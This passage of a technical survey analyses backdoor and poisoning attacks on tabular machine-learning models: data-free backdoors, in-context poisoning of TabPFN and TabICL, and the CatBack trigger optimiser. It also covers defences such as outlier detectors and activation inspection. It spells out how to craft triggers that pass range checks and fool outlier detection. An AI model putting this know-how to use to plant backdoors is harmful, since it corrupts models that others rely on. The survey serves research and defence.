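where *D*<sub>clean</sub> contains substitute records without the trigger, *D*<sub>trigger</sub> contains those with it, and *y*<sub>t</sub> is the target label. The sum over clean records penalises any departure from the original model's logits. These logits take the place of true labels, so it doesn't matter that a forest plot has no income.

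Matching the logits was essential. Lv and colleagues also tried ordinary backdoor training on two classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using pictures of celebrities as the substitute data. The trigger succeeded at least 99.95% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

The weight λ determines how much the trigger counts. It starts at 1, and after each round of training the attacker updates it by the rule

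$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(P_0-P_1)$$

Here *P*₀ is the average cosine similarity between the two models' logits on clean substitute records, *P*₁ is the success rate on substitute records with the trigger, and α is a step size, which Lv and colleagues set to 0.05. Suppose the similarity is 0.98 but the trigger succeeds only 40% of the time. The new weight is

$$1+0.05\times(0.98-0.40)=1.029$$

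so the next round puts slightly more emphasis on the trigger. If the trigger later succeeds every time but the similarity has dropped to 0.90, the weight falls by 0.005. Training stops once both measures exceed thresholds chosen by the attacker.

An image classifier lost 13.7 percentage points of clean accuracy with a constant weight and about one point with the adjustable weight. The attack was also slightly more successful with the adjustable weight. The process is not fully automatic, because in the code instructions for *Data-free Backdoor* (2023), Lv and colleagues also tell the user to lower the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1% after 200 passes through the data.

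The attacker cannot measure accuracy on the real task and has to rely on the similarity between the original and altered models' logits, which can be high even when the predicted class differs. Suppose the original model gives two classes the logits 1.0 and 0.9, and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 1.0. The cosine similarity is 1.8/1.81, or about 0.994, but the predicted class has changed.

### Why unrelated data might be enough

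Lv and colleagues argue that a model being trained on a backdoor mainly learns the link between the trigger and the target label. They say the rest of the input is almost random noise for this purpose, so the attacker can replace it with unrelated data. They also believe that if the altered model produces nearly the same logits as the original on all the substitute data, it will behave similarly to the original on the real task.

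Their image experiments support this. One ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.54% after an attack that used ImageNet photographs as the substitute data, and 79.74% after one that used celebrity faces. The trigger succeeded at least 99.95% of the time in both cases.

Faces and ImageNet photographs both consist of pixels on the same scale and contain edges, textures and shadows. A face therefore activates many of the filters that the model uses to recognise a dog, so matching the logits on faces also protects those filters.

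Columns in unrelated tables may not measure comparable things. The first column is a person's age in the census data and elevation in the forest data. If an attacker matched columns by position without rescaling them, the age column would contain values from 1,859 to 3,858. No person has such an age, so agreement between the models on these records is weak evidence of how they treat people aged 30 and 60.

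The substitute records have to cover the ranges and categories that occur in the real data, and ideally their combinations, because a neural network can change its behaviour in one range of values and leave it unchanged in another. A linear model would not need this coverage. With 14 columns, it has 15 parameters for each logit, so two such models that produce the same logits on 15 sufficiently varied records produce the same logits on every possible record.

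The argument about the trigger is more likely to hold for tables, because a trigger in two columns is the same in every poisoned record, whatever the other columns contain. However, the model later has to detect the trigger among real records, where a value that is unusual in the substitute data may be common.

### The experiment on census data

Lv and colleagues say in their conference slides that they were the first to add data-free backdoors to tabular classifiers. They tested one model, TabNet, on one dataset, Census Income, a set of American census records with 14 columns. The model was trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The substitute dataset was the forest cover data that Pleiter and colleagues also used in their attack.

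The trigger was the value 120,000 in the "fnlwgt" column and "Female" in the "sex" column, and the target label was "Wealthy". Fnlwgt is a sampling weight, roughly the number of people a record represents. Values around 120,000 are common, so the trigger is in-bounds.

Lv and colleagues reduced the substitute data from 50,000 records to 40,000, which took 15 seconds. They added the trigger to about 8,000 of these records, a poisoning rate of 20%. Fine-tuning took another 55 seconds on a single graphics card.

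| Measure | Original model | Model with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on census records | 80.62% | 80.65% |
| Census records with the trigger classified as "Wealthy" | 59.78% | 98.19% |
| Forest records with the trigger classified as "Wealthy" | 61.95% | 100% |

The success rate of 98.19% looks less impressive next to the baseline trigger rate of 59.78%. The backdoor added 38.41 of the 40.22 percentage points still available, a share of

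$$\frac{0.9819-0.5978}{1-0.5978}\approx 0.955$$

or 95.5%. By this measure, the attack worked well.

Lv and colleagues regard the baseline as normal for a task with two classes, but it is hard to explain because the classes differ in size. Only about 24% of the people in the standard census data earn more than $50,000. A model that is wrong on 19.38% of these records would classify only about 43% of them as "Wealthy" even if every error were in that direction. To produce the baseline, the trigger would have to raise this share to almost 60%.

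"Female" should have the opposite effect, because about 11% of the women in the data are high earners, compared with about 30% of the men. The sampling weight is almost unrelated to income. A test set with equal numbers of high and low earners or a mistake in encoding the trigger could explain part of the baseline, but Lv and colleagues mention neither.

The clean accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems if the test set had the usual proportion of low earners. A model that classified everyone as a low earner would then be right about 76% of the time, less than five points below TabNet. Accuracy can also stay the same while predictions for individuals change, as long as there are as many new correct answers as new errors.

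The attack appears to have changed TabNet noticeably. On census records, the two models' logits had an average similarity of 0.938, compared with between 0.975 and 0.998 on real data for the image and text classifiers in the same study. This may be because an unrelated table is a poorer substitute than an unrelated set of photographs, but a single experiment cannot rule out other causes, such as the higher poisoning rate.

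### Matching forest columns to census columns

The forest data have 54 columns, but the model accepts only 14. Most of the census columns are categorical, so the forest data might have a slope or a distance where the model takes an occupation or a marital status. Lv and colleagues do not say how they matched the two tables, either in the paper and its appendices or in the instructions for their code.

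The first 14 columns of the forest data are ten measurements and four zero-or-one columns for the wilderness area. The researchers may have used these 14, but this is a guess.

They probably also rescaled the values. No measurement in the original forest data is close to 120,000, so without rescaling, a model could have learned that any large value in the fnlwgt column means "Wealthy". Nearly all real census records have values above 12,000 in that column, so the altered model would then have misclassified many low earners and lost accuracy.

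Without the matching rule, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or judge how unrelated the substitute data were. If Lv and colleagues converted each forest column to the range of a census column and each code to a valid category, the records were effectively random census records with a few correlations from the forest data.

An attacker could create such records without any substitute dataset. Anyone who uses a tabular model must know its columns and categories, and often their ranges. The attacker could draw a random permitted value for each column and record the original model's logits. The records would describe implausible people, such as a 17-year-old widower with a doctorate, but every value would be valid. Comparing random records with forest records would show whether the forest data contribute anything. Lv and colleagues made a similar comparison for images, using composites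 of four faces, but not for tables.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about real attacks because its trigger is the sampling weight, which statisticians calculate and the people in the records cannot set.

### Other attacks without training data

Earlier data-free attacks worked only on classifiers. Lv and colleagues compared their method with three of these attacks on images. The Trojaning Attack reconstructs training data from the model, which took 5,000 minutes for a face-recognition model. TrojanNet attaches a small extra network that detects the trigger, but an inspector may notice the addition. DBIA works only on vision transformers, which apply attention to images. Lv and colleagues' method had a slightly higher success rate than the Trojaning Attack and TrojanNet, and a much higher one than DBIA (100% compared with 79.25%).

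Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, need neither a substitute dataset nor fine-tuning. They choose one neuron in each layer before the output and edit its weights by hand to form a path through the network. The neuron in the first layer ignores every input outside the trigger. Its output is

$$\max\Big(0,\;c-\sum_{n}|w_n(x_n-t_n)|\Big)$$

where *t*<sub>n</sub> is the trigger's value for input *n*, *w*<sub>n</sub> is the neuron's weight for that input, and *c* is a small positive number. The trigger uses the highest permitted value where the weight is positive and the lowest where it is negative.

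For example, with two columns scaled from 0 to 1, weights of 1 and −1, and *c* = 0.1, the trigger is (1, 0). A record with these values gives an output of 0.1, while a record with values 0.6 and 0.3 is at a distance of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 from the trigger and gives 0. Neurons in later layers multiply the output until it is large enough to decide the prediction.

On five image datasets, this attack always succeeded, lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points and took under a second. Some of the models were ordinary fully connected networks, which people also use for tables, so the method should work on tabular data too. The trigger would pass a range check because its values are the minimum or maximum allowed. But the attacker would have to avoid extremes that many real records share. For example, most people in the census data have capital gains of zero, so zero would be a poor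 trigger value. Cao and colleagues leave transformers to future work, so their method does not yet cover FT-Transformer or SAINT.

Other researchers have used substitute data outside images. *TrojanTime*, the attack by Dong and colleagues, uses it for time series. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) uses a substitute dataset built from open-source projects to attack models that identify radio transmitters by small irregularities in their signals. Radio signals, like photographs, have a common format, so these attacks don't have to match columns. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) uses neither the training data nor a trigger.

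### Pretrained models for tables

People rarely downloaded trained models for tabular data in the past, because each table needed its own model. With TabPFN and TabICL, users now download the weights once and supply new labelled rows, called the context, with each query. One altered copy of the weights could therefore affect many users with different tables.

Nobody seems to have published a backdoor in the weights of such a model. Adding one would be difficult because neither the columns nor the labels have a fixed meaning. The third column might be blood pressure for one user and loan amount for another, and class 1 might mean "died" or "repaid". Getting enough data would be easier, since developers train these models mostly on artificial tables, and an attacker could generate more.

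A further complication, described in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026), is that TabPFN and TabICL by default average the predictions of eight versions of the model, each with its own column order, preprocessing and class numbering. A trigger tied to the third column and a target tied to class 1 would end up in different places in different versions. A backdoor in the weights would probably need a trigger that the model recognises in any column, and a target such as "the rarest class in the context". This is an inference from how the models work, and no experiment has tested it.

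Published attacks poison the context without changing the model's weights. Nassiri and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on one network traffic dataset once they poisoned 2% of the context rows. Even with 20% poisoned, both models classified at least 99.8% of clean records correctly. The attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time whether the trigger was in the first, middle, last or randomly chosen columns.

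For comparison, an XGBoost model trained on clean rows never classified a record with the trigger as benign. This confirms that the trigger values alone do not indicate a benign record, at least for XGBoost. It does not show that XGBoost resists the attack, because the model was not trained on the poisoned rows.

Alparslan studied a simpler attack that uses no trigger and is therefore not a backdoor. The attacker knows which row the model will classify and adds exact copies of it, with the wrong label, to the context. Across 30 datasets with only numerical columns, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, and three copies reversed almost all of them. The false label caused these reversals, since copies with the right label had almost no effect.

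Context attacks require write access to the victim's data, and they stop working when the victim replaces the poisoned rows. An attacker can delete those rows after the prediction to hide the evidence. A backdoor in the weights would not require this access and would remain when the victim changed the context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies evasion attacks, which change neither the weights nor the context.

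In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in a pretrained image model and then train the model to conceal it. The backdoor stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the model on clean data for a new task, and then succeeds up to 97% of the time. Testing the downloaded model for a working trigger before fine-tuning would therefore miss the backdoor. Some users also fine-tune pretrained tabular models on their own tables, but it is unknown whether a dormant backdoor could survive the move to new columns.

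## Triggers that include categorical columns

Most of the triggers described so far change numbers, or ordered grades that researchers treat as numbers. Lv and colleagues did set a person's sex to "Female", but chose that value by hand. In *CatBack*, Tajalli and colleagues use an optimiser to choose changes to every column at once, including unordered ones such as occupation. To do this, they first had to put the categories in some order.

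### Why gradients stall on categories

An attacker can design a trigger for images by starting with a blank pattern and repeatedly using the gradient to change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the target label's score. This works because a slightly brighter pixel is still valid.

Suppose software stores the occupations clerk, nurse, pilot and teacher as 1, 2, 3 and 4. A step of 0.1 from "nurse" towards "clerk" gives 1.9, which matches no occupation and rounds back to "nurse". A larger step reaches "clerk", but only because the two words are next to each other in alphabetical order.

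One-hot encoding removes the false order between categories, but small changes still can't switch one category to another. If "nurse" is (0, 1, 0, 0), changing every cell by 0.1 gives at most (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which is still closest to "nurse". *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching a category moves the row a large, fixed distance, while much smaller changes to numerical columns can fool a model equally well. An attack that limits the total distance therefore has to leave most categories unchanged or let the numerical values change far too much.

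One-hot encoding also adds many columns. In the census data from *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for evasion attacks, it turns 8 categorical columns into 99.

Evasion researchers have faced this problem for years because they borrow heavily from work on images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, classifies 13 of 19 gradient-based attacks on tables as adaptations of image methods.

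One way out is to work with probabilities. Suppose a record is a clerk with probability *p* and a nurse otherwise. The model's average output is

$$p\,f(\text{clerk})+(1-p)\,f(\text{nurse})$$

and its derivative with respect to *p* is *f*(clerk) − *f*(nurse). A small step now has a clear meaning, because it makes "clerk" slightly more likely, and the gradient measures exactly what the switch would achieve. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, also turn the search over categories into a continuous problem that gradients can solve.

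Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) describe such an averaging method in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, along with a method that orders categories by frequency. They say the averaging method has "stronger theoretical grounding", but it requires many more evaluations of the model. They used the frequency method in their experiments, and Tajalli and colleagues adopted that method for CatBack.

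### Ordering categories by frequency

The frequency method gives a category that occurs *c* times the code

$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}$$

where *c*<sub>max</sub> is the count of the most common category in the column. The most common category gets 0, and a category that occurs only once gets 1. For a column with 12 records, the codes are:

| Occupation | Count | Code | Code after breaking the tie |
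|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk | 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Nurse | 3 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Pilot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Clerk" and "nurse" have the same code, so the attacker could not tell them apart when converting the data back. Tajalli and colleagues break such ties with a small offset. The smallest gap between different codes is 0.5, which has its first non-zero digit in the first decimal place, so they set the offset one place lower, at 0.01. They add it in alphabetical order, which leaves "clerk" at 0.50 and moves "nurse" to 0.51. If there are so many tied categories that the offsets make two codes equal, they repeat the procedure.

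Dhurandhar and colleagues designed the codes to explain decisions, for example by finding what a rejected loan applicant would have had to change. Rarity is a reasonable measure for that purpose. Most people in a health dataset do not have cancer, so a cancer diagnosis stands out, and its distance from the most common value reflects how much.

The distance between two other categories means much less. Clerks and nurses are now 0.01 apart, but only because the table happens to contain three of each. The relationship column in the census data, which describes each person's place in the household, is a more serious example:

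| Relationship | Count | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 13,193 | 0 |
| Not in family | 8,305 | 0.37 |
| Own child | 5,068 | 0.62 |
| Unmarried | 3,446 | 0.74 |
| Wife | 1,568 | 0.88 |
| Other relative | 981 | 0.93 |

Nearly half of the husbands and wives earn more than $50,000, compared with about a tenth or less of every other group. Yet the codes for "husband" and "wife" are almost at opposite ends of the scale. A model that predicts income therefore has to give high scores at 0, low scores from 0.37 to 0.74, high scores again at 0.88 and low scores at 0.93. The gradient also depends on how the model behaves between these codes, where there are no training records.

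This odd order does little harm to ordinary predictions, because every category still has its own number. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests on three mixed-type datasets, unattacked models trained on frequency codes were at most 1.4 percentage points less accurate than models trained on one-hot data. The largest loss was relative to ordinary numbering (1, 2, 3 and so on). On bank marketing data, FT-Transformer was 87.0% accurate with ordinary numbering and 82.2% accurate with frequency codes.

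Even when accuracy is good, the gradient may not reliably indicate which category to choose. But the attacker doesn't need a perfect guide, since the victim's model will later learn the trigger from poisoned records.

### Finding one shift for every record

The attacker encodes the data, trains a model on them and collects the records that do not have the target label. The attacker can then keep only the records that the model scores as closest to the target, which leads to smaller changes, but Tajalli and colleagues kept all the collected records in their main experiments.

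The optimiser looks for a single list of shifts δ, one for each column, to add to every record. It starts with shifts of zero and uses gradient descent to minimise the average of

$$-\log f_t(\hat{x})+\beta\,\|\hat{x}-\text{Mode}\|_1+\lambda\,\|\hat{x}-\text{Mode}\|_2^2$$

where *x̂* is the shifted record, *f*<sub>t</sub> is the model's probability for the target label, and Mode is the list of each column's most common value. The first term is small when the model predicts the target. The other two are penalties on the record's distance from the most common values, one on the absolute differences and one on their squares. Tajalli and colleagues set both β and λ to 0.1.

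With these weights, a categorical column can add at most 0.2 to the loss. Raising the target probability from 10% to 90% lowers the first term by about 2.2, so the optimiser will use several rare categories if they help the attack that much. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers scaled the numerical columns. Without scaling, a column such as capital gains, which reaches 99,999 in the census data, would dominate both penalties.

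If a shift takes a value past the highest or lowest in the data, the attacker clips it to that limit. Categories are then rounded to the nearest valid code. Suppose the shifts are +10 for age and +0.4 for occupation, and the oldest person in the data is 90:

| Original record | Shifted age | Shifted code | Poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, teacher | 40 | 0.40 | 40, clerk |
| 52, nurse | 62 | 0.91 | 62, pilot |
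| 85, pilot | 95, clipped to 90 | 1.40, clipped to 1 | 90, pilot |

The shift is the same for every record, but the resulting values differ, as they do with Joe and colleagues' noise trigger. A large shift removes these differences. For example, adding 1 to the occupation code changes the occupation in every record to pilot, and subtracting 1 changes it to teacher.

The first penalty does not reliably limit the number of columns that change, although Tajalli and colleagues say it does, because it measures the distance from the most common values instead of from the original record. If teacher is the most common occupation, for example, clerks, nurses and pilots add to the penalty even when their occupations are unchanged, and the column adds nothing only when everyone is a teacher. Minimizing the penalties alone would therefore replace every category with the most common one, much as Pleiter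 and colleagues' in-bounds trigger does with numbers.

Dhurandhar and colleagues use the same kind of penalty to find a more ordinary record that keeps its original class. To find a change that alters the class, which is closer to what a backdoor attacker wants, they penalise the size of the change itself. This second penalty would be better at keeping the number of changed columns small.

Once the shifts are final, the attacker adds them to randomly chosen training records, changes their labels to the target label and converts the codes back into category names. The victim receives an ordinary table and can encode it in any way. In the experiments, the victim's software numbered the categories, so the attack does not depend on the victim using frequency codes.

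### Valid values in strange combinations

Rounding ensures that each value is a valid category, but the combination of categories can still be inconsistent. For example, a shift could change a woman's relationship from "wife" to "husband" without changing her sex.

The forest data have a stricter rule because their 44 categorical columns are two categories in one-hot form, with four columns for the wilderness area and 40 for the soil type. Each plot should have exactly one 1 in each group, but Tajalli and colleagues treat the 44 columns separately. The most common value in each column is 0, so the penalties favour plots with no wilderness area and no soil type. The paper doesn't report whether its poisoned plots break the one-hot rule. If they do, the simple check that catches an image-style patch on a hospital chart would catch them.

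Tajalli and colleagues also argue that poisoning barely changes the frequencies of the categories, and compare the codes for race and relationship before and after the attack. But the codes barely change when a rare category grows. Suppose the trigger changed the race of 2% of the people in the census data to "Other". The count for "Other" would rise from 271 to about 917, but its code would only fall from 0.990 to 0.966. Anyone who compared the counts with those in an earlier version of the table would notice the change.

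### Results on five datasets

Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack on census, bank marketing, forest cover, credit-card and particle-physics (HIGGS) data. Only the first three contain categorical columns. The census data have 7 categorical and 5 numerical columns, and the bank marketing data have 9 and 6. They attacked FT-Transformer, SAINT, TabNet and XGBoost models, using poisoning rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

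On the forest data, the attack succeeded at least 97.6% of the time for every model, target label and poisoning rate, and on HIGGS at least 94.9%. The census and bank marketing data produced more varied results. These are the success rates for target label 1, which is the high earners in the census data:

| Dataset and model | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, FT-Transformer | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
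| Census, SAINT | 92.4% | 93.4% | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| Census, TabNet | 82.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Census, XGBoost | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Bank, FT-Transformer | 98.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank, SAINT | 10.0% (doubtful) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank, TabNet | 84.7% | 88.2% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Bank, XGBoost | 95.2% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

The doubtful entry, "10.00", may have a misplaced decimal point, because perfect scores appear in the paper as "100.0". The attack's 96.3% success rate against SAINT for the other target label at 1% poisoning supports this reading. But the dataset is so small that 1% is only about 100 records, so the attack could also have failed. The version that Tajalli and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026 has the same entry. It is safest to draw no conclusion from this result.

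Other figures also suggest caution about small differences. On the census data, the attack's success rate against SAINT fell by almost 15 points between 2% and 5% poisoning and then recovered, which is hard to explain by the increase in poisoned records. The researchers did not fix the random seeds, and the tables give one figure per setting with no measure of spread.

Clean accuracy usually stayed close to that of unattacked models, although it fell by about three points in a few settings. When the target was one of the forest types, all four models were more accurate after poisoning, XGBoost by about two points. Poisoning should not improve a model, so the evaluation for that target may have differed from the others.

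The paper does not report the baseline trigger rate, which is the main gap in its results. This rate matters especially for CatBack because the first term of the loss rewards shifts that make an unattacked model predict the target. A perfect optimiser would produce a trigger that works without any poisoning, which is an evasion attack. The census data may make this easy. Their most common categories describe a married man in a professional job, so the penalties and the target "high earner" favour many of the same changes.

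Two tests suggest indirectly that the baseline was not always high. Pruning and retraining FT-Transformer as a defence cut the attack's success rate on the census data to 25%. When the researchers altered a quarter of the columns and retrained TabNet on the changed data, the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the census data and 24% on the forest data. The trigger alone was therefore probably not enough to fool these retrained models.

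### Attacking a model the attacker has not seen

Tajalli and colleagues used XGBoost to test whether the trigger works on a model other than the one it was designed on. XGBoost is built from decision trees, whose output jumps at thresholds and is flat between them, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore designed the trigger on TabNet, poisoned the training data with it and trained XGBoost on the poisoned data.

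The attack often worked better on XGBoost than on TabNet itself. At 2% poisoning on the bank marketing data, it succeeded 97.3% of the time on XGBoost and 88.2% on TabNet. XGBoost learns the trigger directly from the poisoned records, and a few splits may be enough to isolate it. The result would be more surprising for an evasion attack, which relies on two models making the same mistakes.

The researchers also uploaded poisoned data to Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning. Its AutoML service prepares the data, chooses a model and trains it automatically. With 2% poisoning and target label 1, the results were:

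| Dataset | Accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 87.31% | 87.21% | 98.11% |
| Bank marketing | 86.18% | 87.86% | 96.99% |
| Forest cover | 96.19% | 97.33% | 100% |
| Credit card | 99.95% | 99.97% | 100% |
| HIGGS | 76.97% | 76.63% | 100% |

The platform gave no warning about the data, which is good evidence that a company could upload a poisoned table and receive a backdoored model without noticing anything unusual. It is weaker evidence about CatBack in particular, because the researchers did not try a simpler trigger on the platform.

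An attacker may not have the whole dataset either. When Tajalli and colleagues gave the attacker only 10% of it, the success rate stayed above 99% on the three largest datasets but fell to 88–95% on the census data and 52–83% on the bank marketing data. They attribute the drop to the small number of records available to calculate the trigger. Frequency codes could make this worse, since a tenth of the bank marketing data is only about 1,100 records, too few to estimate the counts of rare categories well.

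### Comparison with two simpler triggers

Tajalli and colleagues compared CatBack with Pleiter and colleagues' in-bounds trigger, which uses the most common values of important columns, and with their own table version of an image patch, which uses random values from the valid range. In the census and bank marketing data, the patch changes only one column. Both simpler triggers used only numerical columns. At 2% poisoning and with target label 1, the success rates were:

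| Dataset and trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, most common values | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| Census, random values | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Census, CatBack | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Bank, most common values | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
| Bank, random values | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
| Bank, CatBack | 99.9% | 100% | 88.2% | 97.3% |

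On the forest, credit-card and HIGGS data, all three triggers succeeded more than 93% of the time on every model.

The paper does not explain why the most common values did so badly on the census data, but it may be because many clean records already contain them. About 87% of the people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and nearly half work 40 hours a week. If the trigger consisted of these three values, roughly 10,000 of the 26,048 training records would contain it before any poisoning.

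Suppose 20% of those 10,000 people are high earners. Adding 520 poisoned records (2% of the training set) raises that share to only about 24%. A model that fits the data well would still classify most people with these values as low earners. In Pleiter and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, no real record had all three trigger values.

The XGBoost results support this explanation. XGBoost can isolate a rare combination with a few splits, so the attack's 18.6% success rate against it suggests the combination was not rare. On the bank marketing data, the attack reached 99.3% against XGBoost with the same kind of trigger, so the poisoned records there must have been distinguishable from clean ones. FT-Transformer and TabNet probably failed to learn the rule from only about 200 examples.

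Random values avoid the problem because they are usually uncommon. More than nine in ten people in the census data have capital gains of zero, while the range extends to 99,999. A random value from that range is in bounds, but few clean records are near it. It may also have a high baseline trigger rate, since large capital gains suggest a high income.

The three larger datasets are easier for all the attacks. Most of their numerical columns have many different values, so even the most common values rarely occur together. A poisoning rate of 2% also provides far more poisoned examples, including 9,296 plots in the forest data.

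CatBack's advantage is limited to neural networks on the two smallest datasets. On XGBoost, it did slightly worse than random values on both. On TabNet, it beat random values by 44 points on the census data and 15 points on the bank marketing data. These gains could come from the categorical columns, but CatBack can also change more columns than either rival and chooses its values to suit the target. The researchers did not run CatBack on the numerical columns alone, which would be necessary to separate these explanations.

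They also did not compare it with a simple trigger made of categories. They describe one earlier attack of this kind, Bad-FM, which sets the four most important columns in advertising-click data to their least frequent values. They left it out because they had no code for it and could not reproduce it. A basic version would be easy to build for the census data, where only nine people have the occupation "Armed-Forces" and only one comes from the Netherlands. An attacker could use those two entries as a trigger without encoding any categories or calculating a gradient.

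## Detecting and removing backdoors in tabular models

The defences that researchers have tried on tabular models differ mainly in what the defender must have, such as the training data, the trained model or a set of clean records. A lender who buys loan records can inspect every row before training and later study how the trained model processes each one, but a lender who buys a finished model has only the model and any clean records of its own. Apart from general outlier detection, all the defences come from work on images.

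### Inspecting the records

A range check catches out-of-bounds triggers, such as a forest plot with a recorded elevation of 4,057 metres, as long as its limits come from trusted data or expert knowledge. If the software uses the highest value in the poisoned table as the upper limit, the trigger becomes that limit and the check misses it.

In-bounds triggers pass range checks, so a defender has to look for records that are unusual as a whole. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common outlier detectors on CatBack, their attack that adds the same optimised shifts to every poisoned record. Isolation Forest splits the data at random points in random columns and flags records that end up alone after a few splits. DBSCAN groups records that have enough close neighbours and flags the rest.

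| Data and detector | Clean records flagged | Poisoned records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Census, Isolation Forest | 520 of 25,528 (2.0%) | 0 of 520 |
| Census, DBSCAN | 14,204 of 25,528 (55.6%) | 94 of 520 (18.1%) |
| Forest cover, Isolation Forest | 9,296 of 455,513 (2.0%) | 0 of 9,296 |
| Forest cover, DBSCAN | 63,079 of 455,513 (13.8%) | 2,123 of 9,296 (22.8%) |

Isolation Forest, which flags unusual records, did worse than random guessing. Flagging the same number of records at random would have caught about 10 poisoned census records and 186 poisoned forest records. Isolation Forest rated the poisoned records as more ordinary than clean ones, probably because CatBack's penalties pull every record towards the most common values.

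DBSCAN flagged more than half of the clean census records, so its settings probably didn't suit the data. On the forest data it did better than chance, but only 3% of the records it flagged were poisoned.

A defender could search for what poisoned records have in common. At 3% poisoning, Pleiter and colleagues' in-bounds trigger gives about 11,000 forest records the same three values, a combination that no clean record has, and all of these records are labeled aspen. The poisoning also nearly triples the number of aspen records, from 6,075 to about 17,000.

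The forest data have ten numerical columns, which form only 120 sets of three, so software could quickly find the most frequent combinations of values in each set. Nobody seems to have tested this search as a defence. It would probably miss CatBack, because CatBack's shifts produce different values in different records.

### Measuring how noticeable a change is

To compare triggers, researchers need a scale of how noticeable they are, but no agreed scale exists for tabular data. Pleiter, Tajalli and their colleagues name this as a limitation of their work and don't give any trigger a stealth score. The existing proposals for such a scale come from research on evasion attacks.

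In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) list seven properties of an unnoticeable change. They measure four with formulas: the distance from the original record, the number of changed columns, the distance scaled by each column's spread, and the deviation from the data's usual pattern. They judge the other three from examples: whether the change leaves fixed columns such as date of birth alone, stays within practical limits, and preserves links between columns such as income, age and education.

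For a change of *r*<sub>i</sub> in column *i*, the distance scaled by spread is

$$\sum_i\frac{|r_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

where σ<sub>i</sub> is the column's standard deviation. To measure deviation, they use the Mahalanobis distance, as Joe and colleagues did for hospital charts. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* proposes a different measure,

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(v_i\,r_i)^2}$$

where the weight *v*<sub>i</sub> reflects how likely an expert is to check the column. The paper's example is a bank customer who lies on a loan application. A false salary is risky because the bank will look at it, while a false number of pets will probably escape attention.

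These measures can rank the same changes differently. Suppose income and monthly spending have a correlation of 0.8, the number of pets is unrelated to both, and the expert's weights are 0.5 for income, 0.4 for spending and 0.05 for pets. With all changes in standard deviations, the results are:

| Change | Scaled by spread | Mahalanobis distance | Weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +1, spending +1 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
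| Income +1, spending −1 | 2.0 | 3.16 | 0.64 |
| Pets +2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.13 |

The change to pets is the most noticeable by the first measure and the least noticeable by the last. Only the Mahalanobis distance differs between the two changes to income and spending, one of which raises income and lowers spending.

Scaling by spread is the easiest method, but it covers only numerical columns and ignores combinations of values. Ignoring combinations is a serious weakness because small changes can still break the patterns in a table. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* shows that a standard gradient attack visibly distorts the distribution of the census data even though it limits the size of each change. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, software and specialists can often easily detect changes that ignore the dependencies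 between columns.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for some of these dependencies, but only those that a correlation can express. It would not enforce a rule such as "diastolic pressure is never above systolic pressure". Tajalli and colleagues sketch a score that would combine the similarity of each column with how well the links between columns are preserved. They leave the formula open because the links differ between datasets and may require a specialist to describe them.

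Weighting columns by importance fits a human reviewer best. By this measure, Pleiter and colleagues' in-bounds triggers are rather conspicuous, since they sit in the most important columns, such as a loan's grade and interest rate. But the weights in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* come from each column's correlation with the label, not from real experts, and the experiments leave out unordered categories.

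Plausibility given the other columns seems the most useful of the three measures for a large training table that nobody reads. But they all compare a changed record with its original, which a defender doesn't have. They also miss patterns across records, such as the identical gaps that a missing-value trigger leaves in every poisoned record.

### Inspecting the model's activations

Spectral Signatures uses a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes just before its prediction, to look for poisoned records. The defender runs all the training records with one label through the trained network and finds the direction in which their activations vary most. The defender then scores each record by how far its activations lie from the average along this direction and removes the records with the highest scores.

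This works if the trigger causes most of the variation. Suppose a share *q* of the records with the target label is poisoned, and the average activations of clean and poisoned records are a distance *D* apart. If each group has variance σ² along the line between the two averages, the total variance along that line is

$$\sigma^2+q(1-q)D^2$$

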